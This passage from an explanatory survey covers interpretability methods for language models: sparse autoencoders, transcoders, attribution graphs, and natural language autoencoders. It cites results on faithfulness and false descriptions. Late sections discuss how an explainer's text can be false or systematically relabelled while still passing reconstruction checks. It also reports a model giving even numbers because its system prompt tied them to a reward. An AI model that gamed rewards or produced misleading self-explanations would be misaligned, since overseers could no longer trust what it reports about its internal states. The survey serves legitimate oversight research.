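- **Necessity.** Insert $\bar a + (a - \hat a)$, which keeps the error and removes what the dictionary explains. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, this should do as much damage as inserting the average alone.
- **Control.** To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, subtract Mary's part and add Anna's. Then check whether the model gives the same answer as when the experimenter copies in the real activation from a prompt about Anna.

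The reference dictionary did well on all three. The older type of SAE did well on sufficiency and necessity when trained on indirect-object prompts, but not when trained on ordinary web text. Makelov and colleagues think the narrower data suit the task better. If they are right, a general-purpose SAE may reconstruct activations well on average and still do poorly on one behavior.

Each edit in the control test removed one latent and added one, which is what the reference dictionary needs. The older SAEs did much worse than the reference, even when trained on the task. Two newer types, including TopK, came close to the reference when an algorithm chose the latents that brought the activation nearest to the target. SAEs trained with their decoder directions fixed at random starting values did much worse, so the learned directions matter for the edits.

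An edit could succeed even if the SAE had not separated the recipient from the giver and the order. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of the three, and swapping a single latent would then rewrite the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues guarded against this by measuring what share of the reconstruction each edit removed. Their method needs a task whose relevant attributes are already known, and they admit that most such tasks are rather artificial.

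### Error terms as parts of a circuit

The sentences that real users write don't come with a list of attributes, so researchers would like SAEs to find the mechanism unaided. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from latents for this purpose. They didn't discard the reconstruction error but added it back:

$$x = \hat x + \epsilon(x)$$

Each latent and each error vector $\epsilon$ becomes a node of the circuit. As in the four-number example, adding back the error restores the activation for any list of parts, so the evidence comes from removing nodes.

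One task Marks and colleagues studied is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like" followed by "does" or "do". They used gradients to estimate how much each node affects the choice, kept the nodes above a threshold, and set the others to their average values. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. The tests left the first third of each circuit alone, because early nodes respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words from the ones that defined the circuit.

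An error node contains a whole vector that nobody has explained, so counting it as one node makes the circuit look simpler than it is. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance fell severely, and adding more latents could not fully restore it. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. The latents are still essential, since removing only a few of them destroyed the model's ability to choose the verb, even with every error vector in place.

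They then interpreted two smaller circuits by hand for sentences like the one about the athlete. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others where the intervening clause ends, and others raise the score of the matching verb form. These circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each has a faithfulness of only 0.21. People have therefore interpreted much less of the mechanism than the larger circuits reproduce.

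Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, provide newer evidence from five models with up to 9 billion parameters that individual latents affect behavior. They found the latents that were active both when a model answered a question directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Subtracting these latents from the real activation made the answer less likely, while subtracting other active latents, matched for the total size of the change, had almost no effect. The reconstruction error remains in the activation, so the experiment shows which latents the answer depends on but not whether latents alone could produce a working state.

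### Building activations that never occurred

When an SAE rebuilds a real activation, the encoder decides which latents to use. Giorgi Giglemiani and colleagues chose them by rule in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They worked with the residual stream near the beginning of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token texts. Each composed activation starts from the list of strengths in a real one, and the rules differ in which latents receive those strengths:

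1. **Random latents.** Assign the strengths to latents chosen at random.
2. **Frequency-matched latents.** Replace each active latent with one of the ten latents that are active about equally often.
3. **Structured latents.** Take the strongest latent in the real activation. From the 100 latents closest to it in frequency, choose the one whose cosine similarity with it is nearest to 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations. Then replace every other latent with one that is as similar to the new strongest latent as the original was to the old one.

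They also drew random points, independently of the SAE, from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

The first test measures how far the experimenter has to move a real activation toward some target before the model's final state changes abruptly. With $A$ for the real activation and $D$ for a direction of length 1 toward the target, the activation after $n$ steps is

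$$A + 0.5\,n\,D$$

For each of 1,000 moves, the researchers recorded the step at which the state after the last layer was changing fastest. They compared the distribution of these steps with the one for real targets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. If 60% of the moves toward real targets reach their fastest change by step 45 but only 20% of those toward random points do, the statistic is at least 0.4.

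| Target of the move | Average step of the jump | KS, fixed steps | KS, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 49.6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The fixed-step results for random latents come from a second run, in which the other scores were similar. The KS figures compare where the jumps happen, not the distance between activations, so 0.11 doesn't mean that a structured activation is 89% of the way to a real one.

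With fixed-size steps, the structured latents seem clearly successful, and the researchers conclude that a "bag of SAE latents" without internal structure can't explain real activations. The results in the last column weaken that conclusion. Structured activations lie closer to $A$ than the frequency-matched ones do, so fixed-size steps reach them sooner. To remove this advantage, the researchers also went from $A$ to each target in 100 equal steps, whatever the distance. The structured rule then barely beat frequency matching, and random latents came closer to real activations than either. The paper's text ranks random latents last in this version, but its figures show otherwise. A structured rule without the similarity condition on the strongest latent scored best, at 0.17.

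Lee and Heimersheim raise another problem with the directions. Moving from $A$ toward any target partly subtracts $A$, which weakens everything the original activation contained. They found that these directions change the output more than directions that leave $A$ out. Without the subtraction, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random points with the same covariance. Their main experiments were at layer 6, not near the beginning of the network, but the early jump toward real targets, which served as the standard for the composed activations, may still have little to do with features.

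### Plateaus around real activations

The second test starts from the composed activation instead of moving toward it. It relies on activation plateaus, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel described in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). An activation plateau is the region around a real activation where changes have very little effect on GPT-2's output. Once a change passes a certain size, the effect grows quickly. In one set of examples, the output stayed nearly constant until the activation had turned by about 40°. When the starting point is instead drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output starts to change at once.

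Plateaus might result from error correction. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, so each active feature produces weak false signals for others. Layers that filter out signals below some threshold would keep these from building up. A random change spreads over thousands of features and pushes few of them past the threshold, which would produce a plateau. Heimersheim also offered a more mundane explanation, that GPT-2 behaves strangely on states it never normally reaches.

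Either way, an activation that resembles a real one should have a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each type of activation toward random points and recorded when the state after the last layer had changed by more than a fixed amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus and frequency-matched ones the steepest. Structured activations, which did best in the first test with fixed steps, were about as steep here as random points.

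The researchers checked separately and found that the SAE's error contributed little to this failure. They suggest that the rules may miss other relations between latents, including which ones occur together. For example, a latent for legal citations and one for nursery rhymes could have suitable frequencies and a suitable angle, even if no text would activate both. But the rules also failed to match the full range of similarities between latents in real activations, so co-occurrence may not be the only thing missing. All this evidence comes from one layer and one token position of GPT-2 small.

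Neither test measures what a composed activation represents to the model. In a more demanding experiment, researchers would choose latents to represent a particular sentence and check whether the model continues as it would if given that sentence. They would first have to predict the latents from their descriptions, a step that failed when Paulo and Belrose tried it on Pythia.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong parts

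Researchers can also compose activations from known parts to check whether an SAE finds those parts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known directions, with an average of 34 active in each activation. Unlike the composed activations in GPT-2, these follow rules about which features occur together. Some features tend to be active at the same time, and others form hierarchies, as if "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" is and never together with "bird".

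Different types of SAE were best at reconstructing the activations and at recovering their true features. Matching pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. They reconstructed the activations especially well by using accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activation from several nested groups of latents, recovered the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. No type was perfect, even though these activations are sums of directions, as SAEs assume.

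Nobody knows the true parts of a trained language model, but researchers can check whether two SAEs trained from different random starting points agree. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports this check on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error settled within about 20 passes through the data, but by then the directions in separately trained dictionaries matched no better than random ones would. They kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 further passes. Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters showed the same delay. Stopping training when the error stops falling may therefore produce a largely arbitrary dictionary.

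Some other common evaluations would not detect this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained SAEs on several of these evaluations. Makelov and colleagues could tell the difference on the indirect-object task because they knew what each edit should do.

### Neurons as parts

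A researcher can avoid choosing a dictionary by using the network's own neurons, the individual numbers in its activations. The neurons are the same for every researcher, and together they give the activation with no error term, but an explanation needs many of them.

Marks and colleagues built neuron circuits for the verb-agreement tasks with the same search and compared them with their circuits of latents and error nodes:

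| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents and errors needed for most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed for half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

Removing only a few latents destroyed the models' ability to choose the verb, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. People who rated random examples for Pythia also found latents much easier to interpret than neurons.

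The comparison unfairly favors latents because the first row includes error nodes, each of which holds as many numbers as a whole activation. Without the residual-stream error nodes, the latents reach a ceiling well below the model's performance. Neuron circuits have no such ceiling, since adding neurons eventually restores the complete state. Latents therefore give a researcher a short list of mostly readable parts but leave an unexplained remainder that the model needs, while neurons leave no remainder but make the list about a hundred times longer in Gemma.

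## Replacing whole layers with interpretable substitutes

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation that the network has already computed, so even a perfect rebuild wouldn't explain how a layer produced it. A transcoder instead imitates an MLP layer. It reads the layer's input, computes a sparse list of latents, and adds up their directions to predict the layer's output. The sparse substitute that Paulo and Belrose trained for one layer of Pythia was a transcoder.

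Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to make circuits easier to trace. An SAE latent usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so it is hard to trace how one latent affects another through an MLP layer. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so its latents can be the steps of the explanation.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

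$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the input state of layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of that layer's latents, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for using many latents.

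Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than separate transcoders for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step path in which every latent stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version reduced that path to latents in layer 1. But if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the shorter explanation misdescribes how it works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) reports this kind of mismatch in a toy model whose true mechanism was known.

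### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A full replacement model is the original network with a transcoder's prediction in place of every MLP output. The attention heads still run normally. This is a demanding test because the transcoder at layer 10, for example, receives a state that the earlier substitutes have already altered, but it was trained only on states from the original network.

Suppose each substitute adds an error equal to 1% of the size of the state, and each layer enlarges the error it receives by 10%. In percent, the error after layer $\ell$ is

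$$e_\ell = 1.1\,e_{\ell-1} + 1$$

This gives 1% after the first layer, 2.1% after the second, 3.3% after the third and 41% after the seventeenth. If the layers passed errors on unchanged, the total after 17 layers would be 17%, and if they shrank each error by 10%, it would be 8%. Errors in unrelated directions would partly cancel, so the real total could be lower. A test that restored the original state before every layer would measure a 1% error in all three cases.

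Ameisen and colleagues ran the full test on an 18-layer research model with 17 MLP layers. Their largest transcoder for it had 10 million latents, an average of 88 active latents per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

That figure comes from fairly hard prompts. The researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But the original attention heads also contributed to the agreement. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million latents.

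Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured how the damage grows as more layers are replaced. They used CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written labels. Its 12-layer vision transformer has one token for each patch of the image and a summary token that determines the label. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories:

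| Layers replaced (numbered 0 to 11) | All tokens | Summary token only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 10–11 | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| 7–11 | 62.1% | 61.9% |
| 3–11 | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| 0–11 | 51.1% | 61.7% |

Layers 7 to 9 were the hardest to predict individually, but replacing them did not reduce accuracy. Replacing the earlier layers as well reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points, even though the transcoder predicted those layers better. This is probably because errors in early layers pass through more of the network before they reach the label. When only the summary token uses the substitutes, the patch tokens stay accurate and can still pass correct information to the summary token.

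Cross-layer transcoders had no advantage in this test. With separate transcoders in all 12 layers, accuracy was 53.9%. Accuracy is a more lenient measure than agreement, since two models can have the same accuracy while classifying different images correctly.

### The local replacement model

To study how a model handles one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record at every layer the error $\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ between the real and predicted MLP outputs, the attention patterns (all the heads' attention weights), and the scaling factors that the network uses to normalize its states. The local model adds the recorded errors to the transcoder's predictions and keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed.

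Every activation and output then matches the original exactly. This would happen with any set of latents, as with the remainder in the four-number example, so the match isn't evidence that the latents are correct.

The local model is useful because, with attention and scaling fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the errors. Researchers can draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. An error node contributes to later nodes but has no incoming edges, so researchers can't use the graph to trace where its contribution comes from.

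In one case, a user hid a request for password-stealing software by scrambling the letters and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The local model reproduced the refusal exactly, but nobody could trace its cause from the graph.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, researchers take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. The weight of a path is the product of its rescaled edge weights.

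The replacement score is the total weight of all paths that run from the prompt's tokens to the output without starting at an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or latents, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the two scores as

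$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

$B_{t,v}$ is the total weight of all paths from node $v$ to the output $t$, and the output itself has weight 1. $E$ is the set of token nodes, and $f_v$ is the share of $v$'s input that doesn't come from errors.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error, and the latent gets 80% from a token and 20% from another error. The completeness score is 0.8, and the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. If the path had four such steps instead of two, completeness would still be 0.8 but replacement would fall to 0.41.

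The replacement score favors short paths. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Since the completeness scores are almost equal, much of the gap in replacement may come from shorter paths rather than better predictions.

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. The designs differ in how they choose which latents are active:

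| Rule for choosing latents | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The strongest 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The strongest across all layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| The strongest 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

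The last design did best because it can use more latents where prediction is difficult. With 10 latents in every layer, more than 40% of the variance remained unexplained in layers 15 to 19. The last design used 12 to 14 latents in most of the middle layers and fewer than one in the final layer on average.

The scores are averages over 100 prompts, again chosen to exclude easy predictions. A more accurate transcoder doesn't always score higher. The JumpReLU design had the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which give the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

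Both scores describe local replacement models, so a score of 0.617 doesn't mean that a full replacement model would give the right token 62% of the time. Using recorded attention patterns doesn't lower either score, so a graph could score 1 on both without explaining why any head attends where it does.

### Small language models and image generators

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, studied in software that stores facts between conversations. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement models chose the same next token as the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, depending on the model.

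This comparison doesn't show that Mao and colleagues' transcoders are twice as good as Anthropic's. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks and compared one token per prompt. Each prompt ended partway through a fixed format, which restricts what can come next. In one task, the model only had to choose whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact.

They also don't specify whether the replacement models in this test included error terms, as their models for tracing circuits did. With error terms, the replacement would differ from the original only by rounding error. The average KL divergence was at most 0.0026, which is small enough that rounding might explain it.

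*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from noise in four steps. The model processes the text prompt and the image in separate streams for 19 blocks, then together for another 38. The paper's graphs cover only the first 16 blocks, and each one explains the input to a single latent at one position and step, not a whole image.

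For latents in the image stream, earlier latents supplied 46% of the input that the graphs were meant to explain, error nodes 30%, and the starting noise and prompt 12%. Simplifying the graphs removed the rest. For latents in the text stream, earlier latents supplied 84%. Some of the error nodes' share comes from limiting the size of the graphs, so these percentages aren't equivalent to the scores for Qwen3-8B. They also come from a much less demanding test than the accuracy test on CLIP, where errors could build up through the whole network.

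### Replacing Texas with California

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Researchers therefore test the graph's predictions by changing latents in the original. In the best-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". This suggests that the model first identifies the state and then finds its capital. If so, replacing the Texas latents with California latents should change the answer to "Sacramento".

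To make such a change, the experimenter edits the original model's MLP outputs:

$$y' = y + \sum_i (a_i' - a_i)\,d_i$$

Here $y$ is the real output, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are its old and new strengths. The edit lowers the strengths of the Texas latents and raises those of the California latents. Everything the transcoder failed to predict stays in $y$, so the latents only have to represent the change. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed in these experiments and let the later layers compute the answer.

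The model changes its answer to "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop it from answering "Austin", but few would produce the capital of the inserted state. The result is therefore good evidence for the second step, in which later layers use the state to find the capital. It doesn't test the first step, from Dallas to Texas, because the experimenter inserted California directly. The model might also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin that a strong edit can override.

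Ameisen and colleagues often had to exaggerate their edits to change the model's answer. They frequently set a latent to a negative multiple of its original strength, and they often inserted new latents at well above their usual strengths. They suspect that the latents capture only part of the mechanism. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

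Some of a graph's predictions are almost certain to hold. If a graph shows that latent A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's score, then suppressing A will almost automatically reduce B, because with attention fixed, A's direct effect on B follows from the same weights the researchers used to draw the edge. Only the later effects, on C and the token, test whether the original model works as the graph predicts.

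Ameisen and colleagues checked this more broadly by suppressing every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made identical changes in the local and original models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph predicts effects in the next few layers better than in distant ones.

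Precise predictions can fail even when the general explanation seems right. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using separate latents for the last digits and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the 6, the model output 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model output 91.

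Mazur and colleagues tested whether a graph identifies better latents to change than a simpler method. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual red even when the prompt asks for another color, as with a white stop sign. The researchers suppressed a latent for red together with three others. Choosing those three from a graph worked modestly better than choosing latents that tend to be active at the same time as the red one. The requested color appeared in 82% of images with the graph's choices and 77% with the simpler method's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The graph's choices also destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images compared with 22%.

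### Attention patterns and inactive latents

Freezing attention leaves out the main step of some computations. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, would explain it.

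In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to latents near option B but omits the step in which the model recognizes 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they matter. How the attention heads use these latents is still partly conjecture. Experiments that hold attention fixed can't settle this, because the heads can't respond when a latent changes.

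Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for "can't answer" that other latents suppress when the model recognizes a name. Researchers found these "can't answer" latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not have included them, because they are inactive on that prompt.

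## Reconstructing activations from written explanations

People still have to work out what each latent in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder represents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English instead of latents. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another turns the description back into a vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

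### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the target model, which is the one under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation $h$ in place of one token's encoding, and writes a text $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads $z$, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its state at the last token into the rebuilt activation. Training reduces the average squared error

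$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and every activation has been scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a lower error more likely.

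Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added two things to keep it in plain English:

- **A warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3–0.4.
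- **A KL penalty.** During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer loses reward if its word probabilities move far from those it had after the warm start.

In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the FVE rose. With both additions, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to depend on a code hidden in the exact wording.

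### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. They tested this by editing the description:

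1. Change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the text.
2. Run the reconstructor on the original and edited texts, and take the difference, $\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$.
3. Add this difference to the real state, with a strength $\alpha$ that the experimenter chooses:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

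At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit". The edit succeeded roughly half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common endings. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edit starts from the real state, it keeps everything the description leaves out. A stricter test replaces the whole state with the vector rebuilt from the edited text. In Opus 4.6, this didn't change the model's behavior. In Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An activation built entirely from text can therefore change what the model writes. The Opus result is hard to interpret because the plan may matter more at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

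The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one prompt token and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. But the model's original tendency to give even numbers is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

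A verbalizer can also describe activations that no input produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) composed activations by adding and subtracting the activations of other words, as in an analogy. Most of the descriptions named the word that completes the analogy, but few named the subtracted word.

### How often the text is false

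Many claims in these descriptions are about the input text, so anyone can check them against it. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from the descriptions by the NLA for Opus 4.6 and check them. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details.

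The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring tokens, because these are more often true. Chalnev's *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* similarly reports that the outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding context rather than good descriptions of the activation.

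Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) flipped individual claims and found that the reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when its content is false.

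Some changes to the training seem to reduce false claims. *Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* describes adding a reward for factual accuracy, which reduced false names in one model while keeping the information needed for reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with a set of extensions, some of which let the NLA use several layers and token positions. They also found that performance on every auditing task improved early in training, but that long training can make an NLA worse at some of them.

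### Training on deliberately false descriptions

An experiment from August 2026 tested how much an NLA depends on the descriptions in its warm start. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B normally and another in the same way, except that they told Claude to write descriptions for it in which every statement was false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require believable text.

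| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's own descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the verbalizer's descriptions, at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored the plausibility of each. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the input text or the world, since nobody knows the correct description of the computation. The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the plausibility of the false descriptions and lowered that of the normal ones by almost two-thirds.

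Training removed some kinds of irrelevant text. In another version, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, the share that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help distinguish one activation from another wasted space. False statements can survive training because they may still help distinguish activations.

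The researchers offer two hypotheses, which could both be true. One is that a few true statements carry most of the information. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Each description has about three paragraphs, and the last one is about the final token. Earlier work found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has almost no effect. In a side experiment, an NLA trained only on last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

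The other hypothesis is that the false statements vary with the input in a way the reconstructor can learn. One of Claude's false descriptions, for a workshop on Latin American textile art, traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages, which still indicates that the text is about a traditional craft. To distinguish between the hypotheses, researchers could keep the last paragraph and replace the others with false statements about an unrelated text. If the FVE stayed the same, the original false statements would not be contributing to it.

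Denamganaï proved that the mechanism in this hypothesis could in principle go much further. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" wherever it would have written "dog", and the reverse, and the reconstructor switches the words back before reading. For any reversible relabeling $\sigma$ of the texts,

$$(\text{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \text{AV}) = \text{AR} \circ \text{AV}$$

The rebuilt vectors are identical, so every reconstruction score is the same, but the text would mislead a person reading it. Paraphrasing or translating the text wouldn't expose the problem, because both preserve its meaning, and an incorrect sentence about cats would still be incorrect in French.

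The reconstructor can also rebuild an activation from text that doesn't explain it. In a follow-up, the researchers trained it on the last 64 tokens of the input, copied word for word, and it reached an FVE of 0.81, higher than either NLA's score. This is expected because the reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers, so it can repeat much of the original computation when it receives part of the input.

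The experiment used one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents. Anthropic's NLA for the same model used 100,000 documents and reached an FVE of 0.75. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible claims than either Qwen NLA, so the 7.6% shouldn't be taken as typical of NLAs for larger models. The Opus NLA's FVE is only 0.61, which makes this another case in which a higher FVE goes with less accurate text.

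### Identifying a state without explaining it

False claims about the input are easy to catch, but NLAs are meant to reveal things that aren't in the input, such as what a model is planning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't verify claims of this kind:

1. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it.
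2. A description can identify a state without explaining what it does. For example, a description might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to identify the activation.
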